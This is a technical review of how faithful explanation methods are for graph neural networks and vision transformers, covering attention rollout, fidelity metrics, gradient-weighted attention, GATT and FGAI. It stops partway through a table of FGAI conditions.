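# Faithful interpretation methods for graph neural networks and vision transformers

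## Graph networks, vision transformers and what makes an explanation faithful

Graph neural networks (GNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) are neural networks that make predictions by repeatedly mixing information between the parts of an input. In a GNN, the parts are the nodes of a graph, such as the atoms of a molecule or the papers in a citation network, and information moves along the edges. In a ViT, the parts are square patches of an image, and information can move between any two of them. GNNs are used in drug design, recommendation and fraud detection. ViTs are used to classify images and to find and outline objects in them.

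Graph networks and vision transformers don't output reasons for their predictions, so researchers either compute an explanation afterwards or build one into the network. An explanation ranks or selects the edges, nodes or patches that supposedly account for one prediction. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed. Anyone with the weights can inspect the whole computation, but a mid-sized vision transformer has 86 million parameters, none labelled with its role. This makes faithfulness hard to check directly, so the field relies mostly on indirect tests.

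### Message passing in graph networks

Each node of a graph starts with a feature vector. For an atom this might encode the element; for a paper in Cora, a standard citation dataset, it encodes the words in the document. A GNN layer replaces every node's vector with a new one, which it computes from the old vector and the vectors of the node's neighbours. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write layer $k$ as two steps:

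$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $k$ layers and $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The vectors that pass along the edges are called messages, so the scheme is called message passing. After $k$ layers, a node's vector can depend on everything within $k$ edges of it. To classify a node, the network applies a classifier to that node's final vector. To classify a whole graph, it first pools the final vectors of all the nodes into one, often by summing or averaging them.

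Three versions of this layer recur in work on faithful explanation, and they differ mainly in how much weight each neighbour gets. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), from Xu and colleagues, simply adds the neighbours up:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\Big)$$

The MLP is a small ordinary neural network and $\epsilon$ is a number, either fixed or learned. GIN uses a sum because it preserves more information than a mean or a maximum. For example, if one node has one carbon and one oxygen neighbour and another has two of each, their neighbourhoods have the same mean and maximum but different sums. GIN is still in use, and *GraphNNK* (2026) presents it as a highly expressive model for classifying graphs.

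The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, sets the weights by degree, the number of edges at a node:

$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}}\, W h_u\Big)$$

$W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The degree $\tilde d$ includes one extra connection, which GCN adds from each node to itself. A message from a heavily connected node counts for less, and the content of the message has no effect on its weight. (Xu and colleagues write GCN as a plain mean over the node and its neighbours, which is a simplification.)

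In a graph attention network (GAT) the content does matter. The layer of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, first computes a score for each edge by joining the transformed vectors of its two ends and multiplying the result by a learned vector $\mathbf{a}$. A softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$e_{vu} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^\top [W h_v \,\|\, W h_u]\big), \qquad \alpha_{vu} = \frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{k \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \exp(e_{vk})}, \qquad h_v' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \alpha_{vu} W h_u\Big)$$

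In this formula, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ includes $v$ itself, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers. $\alpha_{vu}$ is the attention weight that node $v$ gives to node $u$. A layer usually runs several such mechanisms, or heads, in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $\mathbf{a}$. It joins their outputs end to end, or averages them if it is the last layer. Veličković and colleagues suggested in passing that analysing the learned weights might help with interpretability, and many later papers took up the idea.

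Most tests of an explanation delete edges, and the effect of a deletion depends on the choice of layer. Suppose a node has the value 1 and its three neighbours, which have no other edges, have the values 2, 2 and 5. This example omits the learned matrices and nonlinear functions, and assumes GAT weights of 0.1 for the node itself and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 for the neighbours. The table shows what the node receives before and after the edge to the neighbour with the value 5 is deleted.

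| Layer | Weights on 1 (self), 2, 2, 5 | Result | Weights on 1 (self), 2, 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN ($\epsilon = 0$) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
| GCN | 0.25, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 3.43 | 0.33, 0.41, 0.41 | 1.97 |
| GAT | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.8 |

Deleting a neighbour in GIN subtracts exactly what that neighbour contributed. In GCN and GAT, the deletion also raises the weights of the remaining nodes, so the change in the result reflects both the lost contribution and the reweighting.

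### Attention in vision transformers

The transformer comes from language processing, where it works on a sequence of word pieces, or tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. The resulting model, ViT, cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches. Each patch consists of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours), which a learned linear map turns into a vector of fixed length $D$.

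Before the first layer, the network also adds a class token and position embeddings. The class token is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image. The network places it in front of the patches, making 197 tokens, and uses its state after the last layer to represent the whole image. The position embeddings are learned vectors that the network adds to the tokens to mark where each patch was in the image. Without them, the patches form an unordered set, but leaving them out lowered accuracy only from about 64% to 61% in a test that fitted a linear classifier to a few labelled ImageNet images per class.

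Every layer then mixes the tokens by attention. Learned linear maps produce three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ depends on the dot product of the query of $i$ with the key of $j$. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$,

$$A = \text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\Big), \qquad \text{output} = AV$$

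where $D_h$ is the length of a query. Row $i$ of $A$ holds the attention weights of token $i$, which add up to 1, and the token receives the average of all the value vectors under those weights. This is close to what GAT does, on a graph where every token neighbours every other. Veličković and colleagues noted that their own mechanism, in its most general form, would let every node attend to every other node; they brought the graph in by computing scores only for pairs that an edge connects.

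A ViT also has several heads per layer. ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the original paper, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so a single image produces 144 attention matrices, each 197 by 197. Showing "the attention" of the model requires picking one of these matrices or combining them.

Attention is only part of a layer. If $z$ stands for the tokens that enter it, the full computation is

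$$z' = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z')) + z'$$

where MSA is the attention step with all its heads, LN rescales each vector to a standard size, and the MLP processes each token separately. The terms $+\,z$ and $+\,z'$ are residual connections. They mean that each step adds something to a token's vector and does not replace it. Information about a patch can therefore pass through a layer without going through attention at all, and the attention weights contain no trace of that route. After the last layer the network takes the class token alone and multiplies it by a learned matrix, which yields one score per class. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

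Dosovitskiy and colleagues also measured how far across the image each head attends. In the lower layers, some heads already attended to much of the image while others attended only to nearby patches. In the second half of the network, most heads attended widely. Tokens there combine information from many patches, so a large attention weight on a token does not necessarily mean that its original patch was important.

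### What an explanation looks like

For a GNN, an explanation is usually a mask, which gives a number to each edge, node or feature. A mask of only 0s and 1s selects a subgraph, while graded numbers rank the parts so that the reader can keep the top few. A common test dataset has 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. A mask for a prediction about one of these molecules might pick out the bonds of a nitro group (NO₂), which chemists know to be mutagenic. For a ViT, the explanation is a heat map of patch scores, scaled up to the size of the image and shown as colour.

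*A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes post-hoc methods as procedures that explain a trained model with frozen weights using its inputs and outputs, and sometimes also its gradients or internal parameters. Self-explaining GNNs build the explanation into their architecture. One module $g$ selects a subgraph from the input graph $G$, a second module $f$ predicts the label from that subgraph, and training adjusts both together so that $f(g(G))$ matches the correct label. According to the survey, post-hoc methods may pick up features that merely correlate with the task, while self-explaining models often lose some accuracy.

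ViTs are hard to place in this division. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, count them as self-explaining because attention weights are computed during prediction. But many researchers also apply post-hoc methods to ViTs, and those methods can produce quite different heat maps from the same attention matrices. An explanation that comes from inside a model can still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as a post-hoc explanation.

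### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Jacovi and Goldberg call an interpretation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They wrote about language models, but work on graphs and images has adopted their account. The account is more an intuition than a definition, because it doesn't specify what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. In the literature, they found that researchers relied on tests instead of a precise definition, and that these tests rested on three assumptions. They presented the assumptions as a description of what researchers do and left the discussion of their merits for later.

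The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. An explanation method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. The assumption looks too strong if the models only have to agree on a test set. Suppose every toxic molecule in a dataset contains both a nitro group and a certain ring. One network could respond to the nitro group and another to the ring. The two would agree on every molecule, but faithful explanations of them would have to differ.

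Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives different explanations for nearly identical inputs and outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this test is more useful for refuting a method than for confirming one, since a single failing pair of inputs refutes it, while confirming it would require checking a very large number of inputs.

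The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps and edge masks need something like this assumption because they score each part separately. Tests that erase the highest-scored parts and check whether the prediction changes need it too. Independence is doubtful for any deep network. If a model responds only when two patches occur together, a heat map has to divide the credit between them even though there is no correct way to do so.

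Because these assumptions are shaky, it is easy to find cases where a method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, since any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They call instead for judging how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs. This seems the right way to read most experimental results on GNNs and ViTs, which compare methods with each other and seldom establish whether any of them is strictly faithful.

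Plausibility, unlike faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation convinces people or matches what they expect. Suppose an image classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A heat map that highlights the hull would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the water would be more faithful even though it would look like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that evaluations of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They would also exclude human-written labels for the correct explanation, because those record what a model ought to use rather than what it does use. Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness can do harm. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how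 the model made the prediction.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input or the model changes slightly. A common measure is top-k overlap, the fraction of the $k$ highest-scored items that two score vectors share. If a node's top three neighbours are 2, 5 and 9 before a change and 2, 5 and 7 after it, the overlap is 2/3. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, give an example of instability in a GAT that sorts nodes into two classes. After they added a few edges and a new node to a small graph, the top-ranked entries of one node's attention vector changed, and so did the prediction for that node.

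They take this as evidence that the attention weights are not a faithful explanation, but the example is ambiguous. The prediction changed along with the weights, so the model may have computed something different, in which case a faithful explanation should have changed too. Under the prediction assumption, a changed explanation is evidence of unfaithfulness only when the output stays the same. A stable explanation can also be unfaithful. A method that highlights the four central patches of every image has perfect top-k overlap under any perturbation but reveals nothing about the model. The researchers who first proposed "faithful ViTs" and the team that reproduced their work disagree about whether stability amounts to faithfulness.

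### Necessity, sufficiency and the deletion curve

The most common tests of faithfulness remove parts of the input and record how the output changes. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) borrows two terms from logic to describe these tests. If S implies N, then S is sufficient for N, and N is necessary for S. An explanation is sufficient if keeping only that part of the input preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction.

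*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the scores that most of the GNN literature uses. Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the model assigns, on graph $G$, to the class it originally predicted, and let $S$ be the explanation. For a single graph,

$$\text{Fid}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{Fid}^- = f(G) - f(S)$$

and the reported score is the average over all test graphs. Fid+ measures necessity, and higher is better. Fid- measures sufficiency, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives a molecule a probability of 0.9 of being mutagenic. With the explanation removed, the probability falls to 0.3, so Fid+ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. With only the explanation kept, it is 0.85, so Fid- is 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05. By both measures this is a good explanation. Fid- can also drop below zero, which happens when the discarded part of the graph had been counting against the predicted class.

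A coarser version checks only whether the predicted class changes. With two classes, the molecule above would score 1 on Fid+ (0.3 is below one half, so the class flips) and 0 on Fid-. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also reports merging the two probability scores by taking the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-, which is about 0.74 here.

An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, a molecule may have two nitro groups, either of which is enough for the model to predict "mutagenic". An explanation that marks only one of them is sufficient, so its Fid- is near zero. It is not necessary, because the model still predicts "mutagenic" from the other group when the marked one is removed, so its Fid+ is also near zero. A low Fid+ therefore does not always mean that the marked part is irrelevant.

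A high Fid+ also means little unless the size of the explanation is known. As *Zorro* (2021) points out, the entire input, offered as its own explanation, already gets the maximum score. Papers therefore report sparsity, the fraction of the input that the explanation leaves out, alongside the fidelity scores. For models that predict a quantity instead of a class, where no natural maximum exists, *MEGAN* (2022) compares each explanation with the average of ten random masks of the same size. The same comparison would be informative for classifiers. Plain fidelity scores can mislead even at a fixed size, a problem that later revisions of the scores try to address. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports a synthetic dataset on which Fid+ peaked with half of the true explanation's edges missing.

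Papers use the names of these metrics inconsistently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes Fidelity+ as starting from an empty input and adding the highest-scored features one by one, which is closer to a test of sufficiency. Kakkad and colleagues use "fidelity", without a plus or minus sign, for a score that keeps only the explanation. A reported score is therefore hard to interpret without checking how the paper defines it.

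Fid+ and Fid- test an explanation at a single cut, between the parts it includes and the parts it leaves out, while the deletion curve tests the whole ranking. The tester removes the highest-scored parts first, in steps, and plots the model's probability or accuracy against the fraction removed. If the ranking is good, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. For example, if the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as successive quarters of the patches are removed, the area is about 0.33, using straight lines between the points. A poorer ranking that gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the same start has an area of 0.55. The tester can also remove the lowest-scored parts first, in which case the curve should stay high and a larger area is better. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*,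 ran both versions on ViTs, masking from 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps of 10% and measuring accuracy at each step.

Models are trained on whole images and intact graphs, so an image with blank squares or a molecule with missing bonds may be unlike anything in the training data. This problem is called distribution shift. If the model's output then drops, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the evidence that the explanation marked.

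## Reading attention weights as explanations

The network computes attention weights on the intact image or graph while making its prediction, so reading them takes almost no extra computation and avoids the distribution shift that altered inputs can cause. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and link one token or node directly to another, so they look like a ready-made ranking of importance. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) gives this direct link as the reason researchers often use them to explain ViTs. For graphs, Hu and colleagues take the order of a node's attention weights to reflect the importance of its neighbours.

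### Raw attention from the last layer

The simplest way to make a heat map is to average the last layer's attention matrices across heads and plot the class token's row. The classifier takes only the class token as input, so this row shows which tokens the class token drew on in that layer. According to *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026), the method is widely used because it is simple.

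Last-layer attention weights can mislead because a token in that layer no longer stands for its own patch. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect on a six-layer language model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and compared the change in the probability of the correct answer with the class token's attention weights. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

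### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It assumes that half of each token's new vector comes from the residual connection and half from attention, and that mixing is linear, so that shares multiply along a path. With $H$ heads and $L$ layers, counted from the input,

$$\hat A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(l,h)}\Big), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots \hat A^{(1)}$$

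The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual path. The heat map is again the class token's row, now of the product.

The example network has two layers, one head, a class token and two patches. The table gives the relevant rows, and the three numbers in each are for the class token, patch 1 and patch 2.

| Layer and token | Attention weights | Averaged with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, class token | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
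| Layer 1, class token | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Layer 1, patch 1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.55, 0.4 |
| Layer 1, patch 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 |

Raw last-layer attention favours patch 1 by 0.6 to 0.2. Rollout adds up every route from the class token back to each patch:

- Patch 1: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.23
- Patch 2: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

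The order reverses because the first layer had already mixed much of patch 2 into patch 1. The remaining 0.5 goes to the class token itself.

In the verb experiment, rollout raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. Abnar and Zuidema also tested a larger pretrained language model on film reviews, where rollout raised the correlation with input gradients, another measure of importance, only from 0.09 to 0.13.

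The even split between the residual path and attention is a convention, not a value measured from the model. The choice matters a good deal, since without the identity matrix the two patches in the example would score 0.12 and 0.68. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* that the method also omits the value vectors, the matrix that maps the heads' output back into the token, the rescaling steps and the MLPs. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads but decline to call it a faithful attribution.

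They also examine a side effect of the multiplication. When many matrices with rows that add up to 1 are multiplied together, the rows of the product can converge on one common profile. Their measure of the remaining difference is the Dobrushin coefficient, half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(P) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|$$

If $\kappa$ is near zero, the class token's row is nearly the same as every other token's, so the heat map shows little that is specific to the class token. In transformers that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict age from blood chemistry, the rows grew more alike with depth. The researchers point out that such convergence alone is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

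However, rollout maps are very stable. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet images in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. On ViT-Base, rollout changed least under small changes to the input, with a sensitivity of 0.090 against 0.186 for the next best method. But its highest-scored pixel fell inside the box around the object in only 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random pixel. A map can miss the object and still be faithful, but we would expect a method that blurs tokens together to produce maps that change little and locate objects poorly. Rollout was undefined for the other six transformers in the comparison because they have no class token.

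### A large weight on an empty vector

Suppose the class token gives patch A a weight of 0.9 and patch B a weight of 0.1, and the value vector of patch A is zero. The attention step then outputs

$$0.9 \cdot \mathbf{0} + 0.1 \cdot v_B = 0.1\, v_B$$

The output comes entirely from patch B, but raw attention gives patch A a score nine times higher. Rollout multiplies the same weights, so it carries this error through every layer.

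A small attention weight can contribute more to the output than a large one if its value vector is long enough. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20, which adds a vector of length 2 to the sum. That is twice the length of what a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 would add.

Real models come close to the zero-vector case. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) rewrote the output of an attention head as $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value vector of token $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix. They then measured the length of each term $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ in the language model BERT. The marker that separates two passages of text received very large attention weights but contributed little, because its transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation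 between the marker's attention weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69. They interpret this as a way for a head to add almost nothing to the output when it attends to the marker.

Patch A adds nothing to the sum, but it still affects the output by reducing the weight on patch B. If a tester removed patch A from the attention step, the softmax would raise the weight on patch B from 0.1 to 1, and the output would grow tenfold. A removal test would therefore count patch A as important, while a measure of contributions would give it zero.

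### Attention weighted by gradient and relevance

Raw attention and rollout also produce the same map for every class. If an image contains an elephant and a zebra, the explanation for "elephant" is identical to the explanation for "zebra". Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, replaced the attention matrix in rollout with one that depends on the class $t$:

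$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^{(l,h)} \odot R^{(l,h)}\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A^{(L)}\bar A^{(L-1)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}$$

The matrix $\nabla A$ holds the gradient of the score for class $t$ with respect to each attention weight, so an entry is positive where a slightly larger weight would raise that score. The matrix $R$ holds the relevance of each weight, which the method computes by passing the class score backwards through the network. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the superscript $+$ means that negative results are set to zero. The heat map is the class token's row of $C$.

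Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient removes the weight on an empty value vector. Since the attention output is $O = AV$, the gradient for the weight from token $i$ to token $j$ is the dot product of $\partial y_t / \partial O_i$ with $V_j$. If $V_j$ is zero, the gradient is also zero, and so is its product with the 0.9 in the example.

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent.

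| Method | Highest-scored pixels first (lower is better) | Lowest-scored pixels first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 |

They describe the advantage over earlier methods as large, but over rollout it is only 3 points in one test and 1 point in the other. An ablation that used only the last layer, with gradient and relevance but no multiplication across layers, scored 18.01 and 52.43. Most of the improvement over raw attention therefore comes from weighting the attention by gradient and relevance, and tracing it back through the other layers adds little.

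### Keeping the evidence against a class

By setting negative values to zero, Chefer's method discards every patch that counts against the class. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep these patches in a method called BiCAM. For each layer, the score of patch $j$ is

$$m_j^{(l)} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{h,j}^{(l)}\,\big(V_{h,j}^{(l)} \cdot w_h^{(l)}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the class token's attention to the patch, $V$ is the patch's value vector and $w$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's attention output. A positive score means that the patch pushes the class score up, and a negative score means that it pushes it down. BiCAM adds up the scores over the last two thirds of the layers and never multiplies layers together. In an image with an elephant and a zebra, asking about the elephant gives the elephant positive scores and the zebra negative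 ones, and asking about the zebra reverses the signs. The signs describe very small changes to the model's internal vectors. They don't guarantee that removing the zebra would raise the score for "elephant".

Su and Luo removed the 196 patches one by one, once starting with the least important and once with the most important. They defined faithfulness as the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.382, against 0.269 for rollout, 0.340 for Chefer's method and 0.369 for AGCAM, an earlier method that combines attention with gradients. BiCAM's lead over AGCAM comes entirely from removing the least important patches first (0.548 against 0.530). AGCAM is slightly better when the most important go first (0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better). The reason may be that the negative scores mainly help to order the bottom of the ranking. On VOC photographs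 with objects of two classes, rollout fell much further behind, scoring 0.148 against BiCAM's 0.463, presumably because it cannot distinguish the two objects.

BiCAM softens the attention weights by dividing the scores by 2 before the softmax, so its explanation uses different weights from those in the model. Su and Luo chose this divisor and the range of layers based on how well the maps located objects, rather than on faithfulness. On VOC, a divisor of 3 would have raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490, and using all the layers would have raised it to 0.475.

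### Steering rollout with a class signal

Another approach keeps the multiplication across layers and steers it towards one class. *GMAR* does this by weighting the heads by their gradients before rollout, but in later tests by the same team *GMAR* (2025) gave almost the same results as plain rollout. Those tests come from Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, who weight the tokens instead. They first run Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks that scores locations by combining a layer's features with the class gradient. They rescale the patch scores to lie between 0 and 1, set the class token to 1, and call the result the prior $d$. Each layer then uses

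$$\hat T_{ij}^{(l)} = \big(A^{(l)} + I\big)_{ij}\, d_i\, d_j, \qquad T_{ij}^{(l)} = \frac{\hat T_{ij}^{(l)}}{\sum_k \hat T_{ik}^{(l)}}$$

and the product of the matrices $T^{(l)}$ replaces the rollout matrix. The factor $d_i$ has no effect, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge, because it appears in every entry of row $i$ and cancels in the division. What remains is a rollout in which every token passes on information in proportion to its Grad-CAM score.

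On ViT-Base, with 800 ImageNet images, the method had an area under the deletion curve of 0.249, compared with 0.397 for rollout and 0.309 for Chefer's method (lower is better). But Grad-CAM alone scored 0.248 and AGCAM 0.235, so on this test the propagation did not improve on the signal that guided it. It did help with sufficiency. When only the top tenth of the patches were visible, the model kept 63% of its original confidence on average, compared with 57% for Grad-CAM. On the smallest ViT, the method did worse than plain rollout on deletion, scoring 0.200 against 0.187.

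Jo and colleagues also measured class sensitivity by comparing the maps for the predicted class and its closest rival. Rollout scored 0.000 and their method 0.259. (Their printed formula, $1 - \rho/2$ for a rank correlation $\rho$, would give identical maps a score of 0.5, so they probably used $(1-\rho)/2$.) Applying the prior once, after an ordinary rollout, gave 0.252. As in Chefer's ablation, most of the improvement came from the class signal and little from the method of propagation through the layers.

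### Attention in graph networks

Like a ViT weight, a GAT weight $\alpha_{vu}$ does not by itself measure how much an input contributes. Node $v$ receives $\alpha_{vu} W h_u$ from neighbour $u$, so a neighbour with a large weight contributes little if its transformed vector $W h_u$ is short. The weight also belongs to a single layer and head, and it does not show which class the message supports.

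In the original GAT there is a further problem, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, found in the scoring formula. The learned vector $\mathbf a$ multiplies two vectors joined end to end, so it splits into two halves:

$$e_{vu} = \text{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf a_1^\top W h_v + \mathbf a_2^\top W h_u\big)$$

For a given node $v$, the first term is the same for all neighbours. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so their ranking by attention weight depends only on $s_u = \mathbf a_2^\top W h_u$, which does not involve $v$. Suppose three neighbours have $s_u$ of 2, 1 and −1, and LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2. Their weights are 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 when the first term is 0, and 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23 when it is −4. The second distribution is flatter, but the order is the same, as it would be for any other node with these neighbours.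 With several heads, each head has its own fixed order.

Brody and colleagues built a task in which each node has to look up its answer at a different neighbour. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data. Their revised network, GATv2, applies $\mathbf a$ after the nonlinearity,

$$e_{vu} = \mathbf a^\top\, \text{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_v \,\|\, h_u]\big)$$

and solved the task perfectly. For explanation, the consequence is that a top-ranked neighbour in a GAT is not necessarily one that node $v$ singled out. The head may rank it first for every node it is connected to.

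GNN studies have usually combined layers by averaging an edge's weights across them. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, instead follow each message to the node that the network is classifying. Their method, GATT, finds every place where an edge enters the computation and multiplies its weight there by the weights on the rest of the path. For the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ and a target node $v$,

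$$\phi_{ij}^{v} = \sum_{m=1}^{L}\big[A^{(L)}A^{(L-1)}\cdots A^{(m+1)}\big]_{vj}\,\big[A^{(m)}\big]_{ji}$$

where the product is the identity when $m = L$. This is close to rollout, but it scores edges and needs no added identity matrix, because each node in a GAT already attends to itself. In their example, an edge leads straight to the target node and has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The first-layer message must then pass through the target's attention to itself, which is also 0.25. The edge scores 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, whereas averaging the layers would give 0.575.

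To test the scores, Shin and colleagues set one edge's attention score to zero before the softmax and recorded the drop in the predicted class's probability. For a two-layer GAT on Cora, the correlation with these drops was 0.85 for GATT scores and 0.18 for layer averaging. For GATv2, the correlations were only 0.10 and 0.01. GATT still separated the edges that changed GATv2's predicted class from those that didn't, with an AUROC of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

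The test itself may explain part of the weak correlation. It sets an edge's score to zero before the softmax, which does not make the edge's weight zero and raises the weight if the original score was negative. GAT's LeakyReLU keeps negative scores close to zero, but GATv2 has no such limit, so the test may have strengthened some of the edges it was meant to weaken.

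## Training graph attention to stay stable (FGAI)

Faithful Graph Attention-based Interpretation (FGAI), by Hu and colleagues, retrains the attention weights of a trained GAT to give it a new attention mechanism, whereas GATT leaves the trained network unchanged and combines its attention weights more carefully. The new mechanism should rank neighbours and predict classes almost as the old one did, but change less when someone alters the graph.

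The instability can be severe. On Amazon-Photo, a graph of 7,650 products with edges between products that customers often buy together, a GAT reached an F1 score of 0.82. With one label per node, this version of F1 equals accuracy. An attack that added 20 nodes with random edges, and tuned their features to do as much damage as possible, reduced F1 to 0.24. With FGAI, F1 was 0.87 before the attack and 0.86 after it. The paper gives the number of random edges as 20, presumably per new node, since 20 in total could hardly change the predictions for more than half of the graph.

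### Top-k overlap and the four conditions

FGAI compares rankings by their top-k overlap. With $T_k(x)$ for the positions of the $k$ largest entries of a vector $x$, this is

$$V_k(x, x') = \frac{1}{k}\,\big|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')\big|$$

The measure ignores the order within the top $k$ and the size of the weights. The vectors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) have an overlap of 1 for $k = 2$ and 0 for $k = 1$.

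Write $w$ for the original attention vector of a node, $\tilde w$ for the new one, and $y(w)$ for the class probabilities that the network outputs for the node when it uses $w$. FGAI sets four conditions for every node:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Similar ranking | $V_{k_1}(\tilde w, w) \ge \beta_1$ |
| Stable ranking | $V_{k_2}(\tilde w, \tilde w + \rho) \ge \beta_2$ for all $\rho$ with $\lVert\rho\rVert \le R_1$ |
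| Similar prediction | $D(y(\tilde w), y(w)) \le \alpha_1$ |
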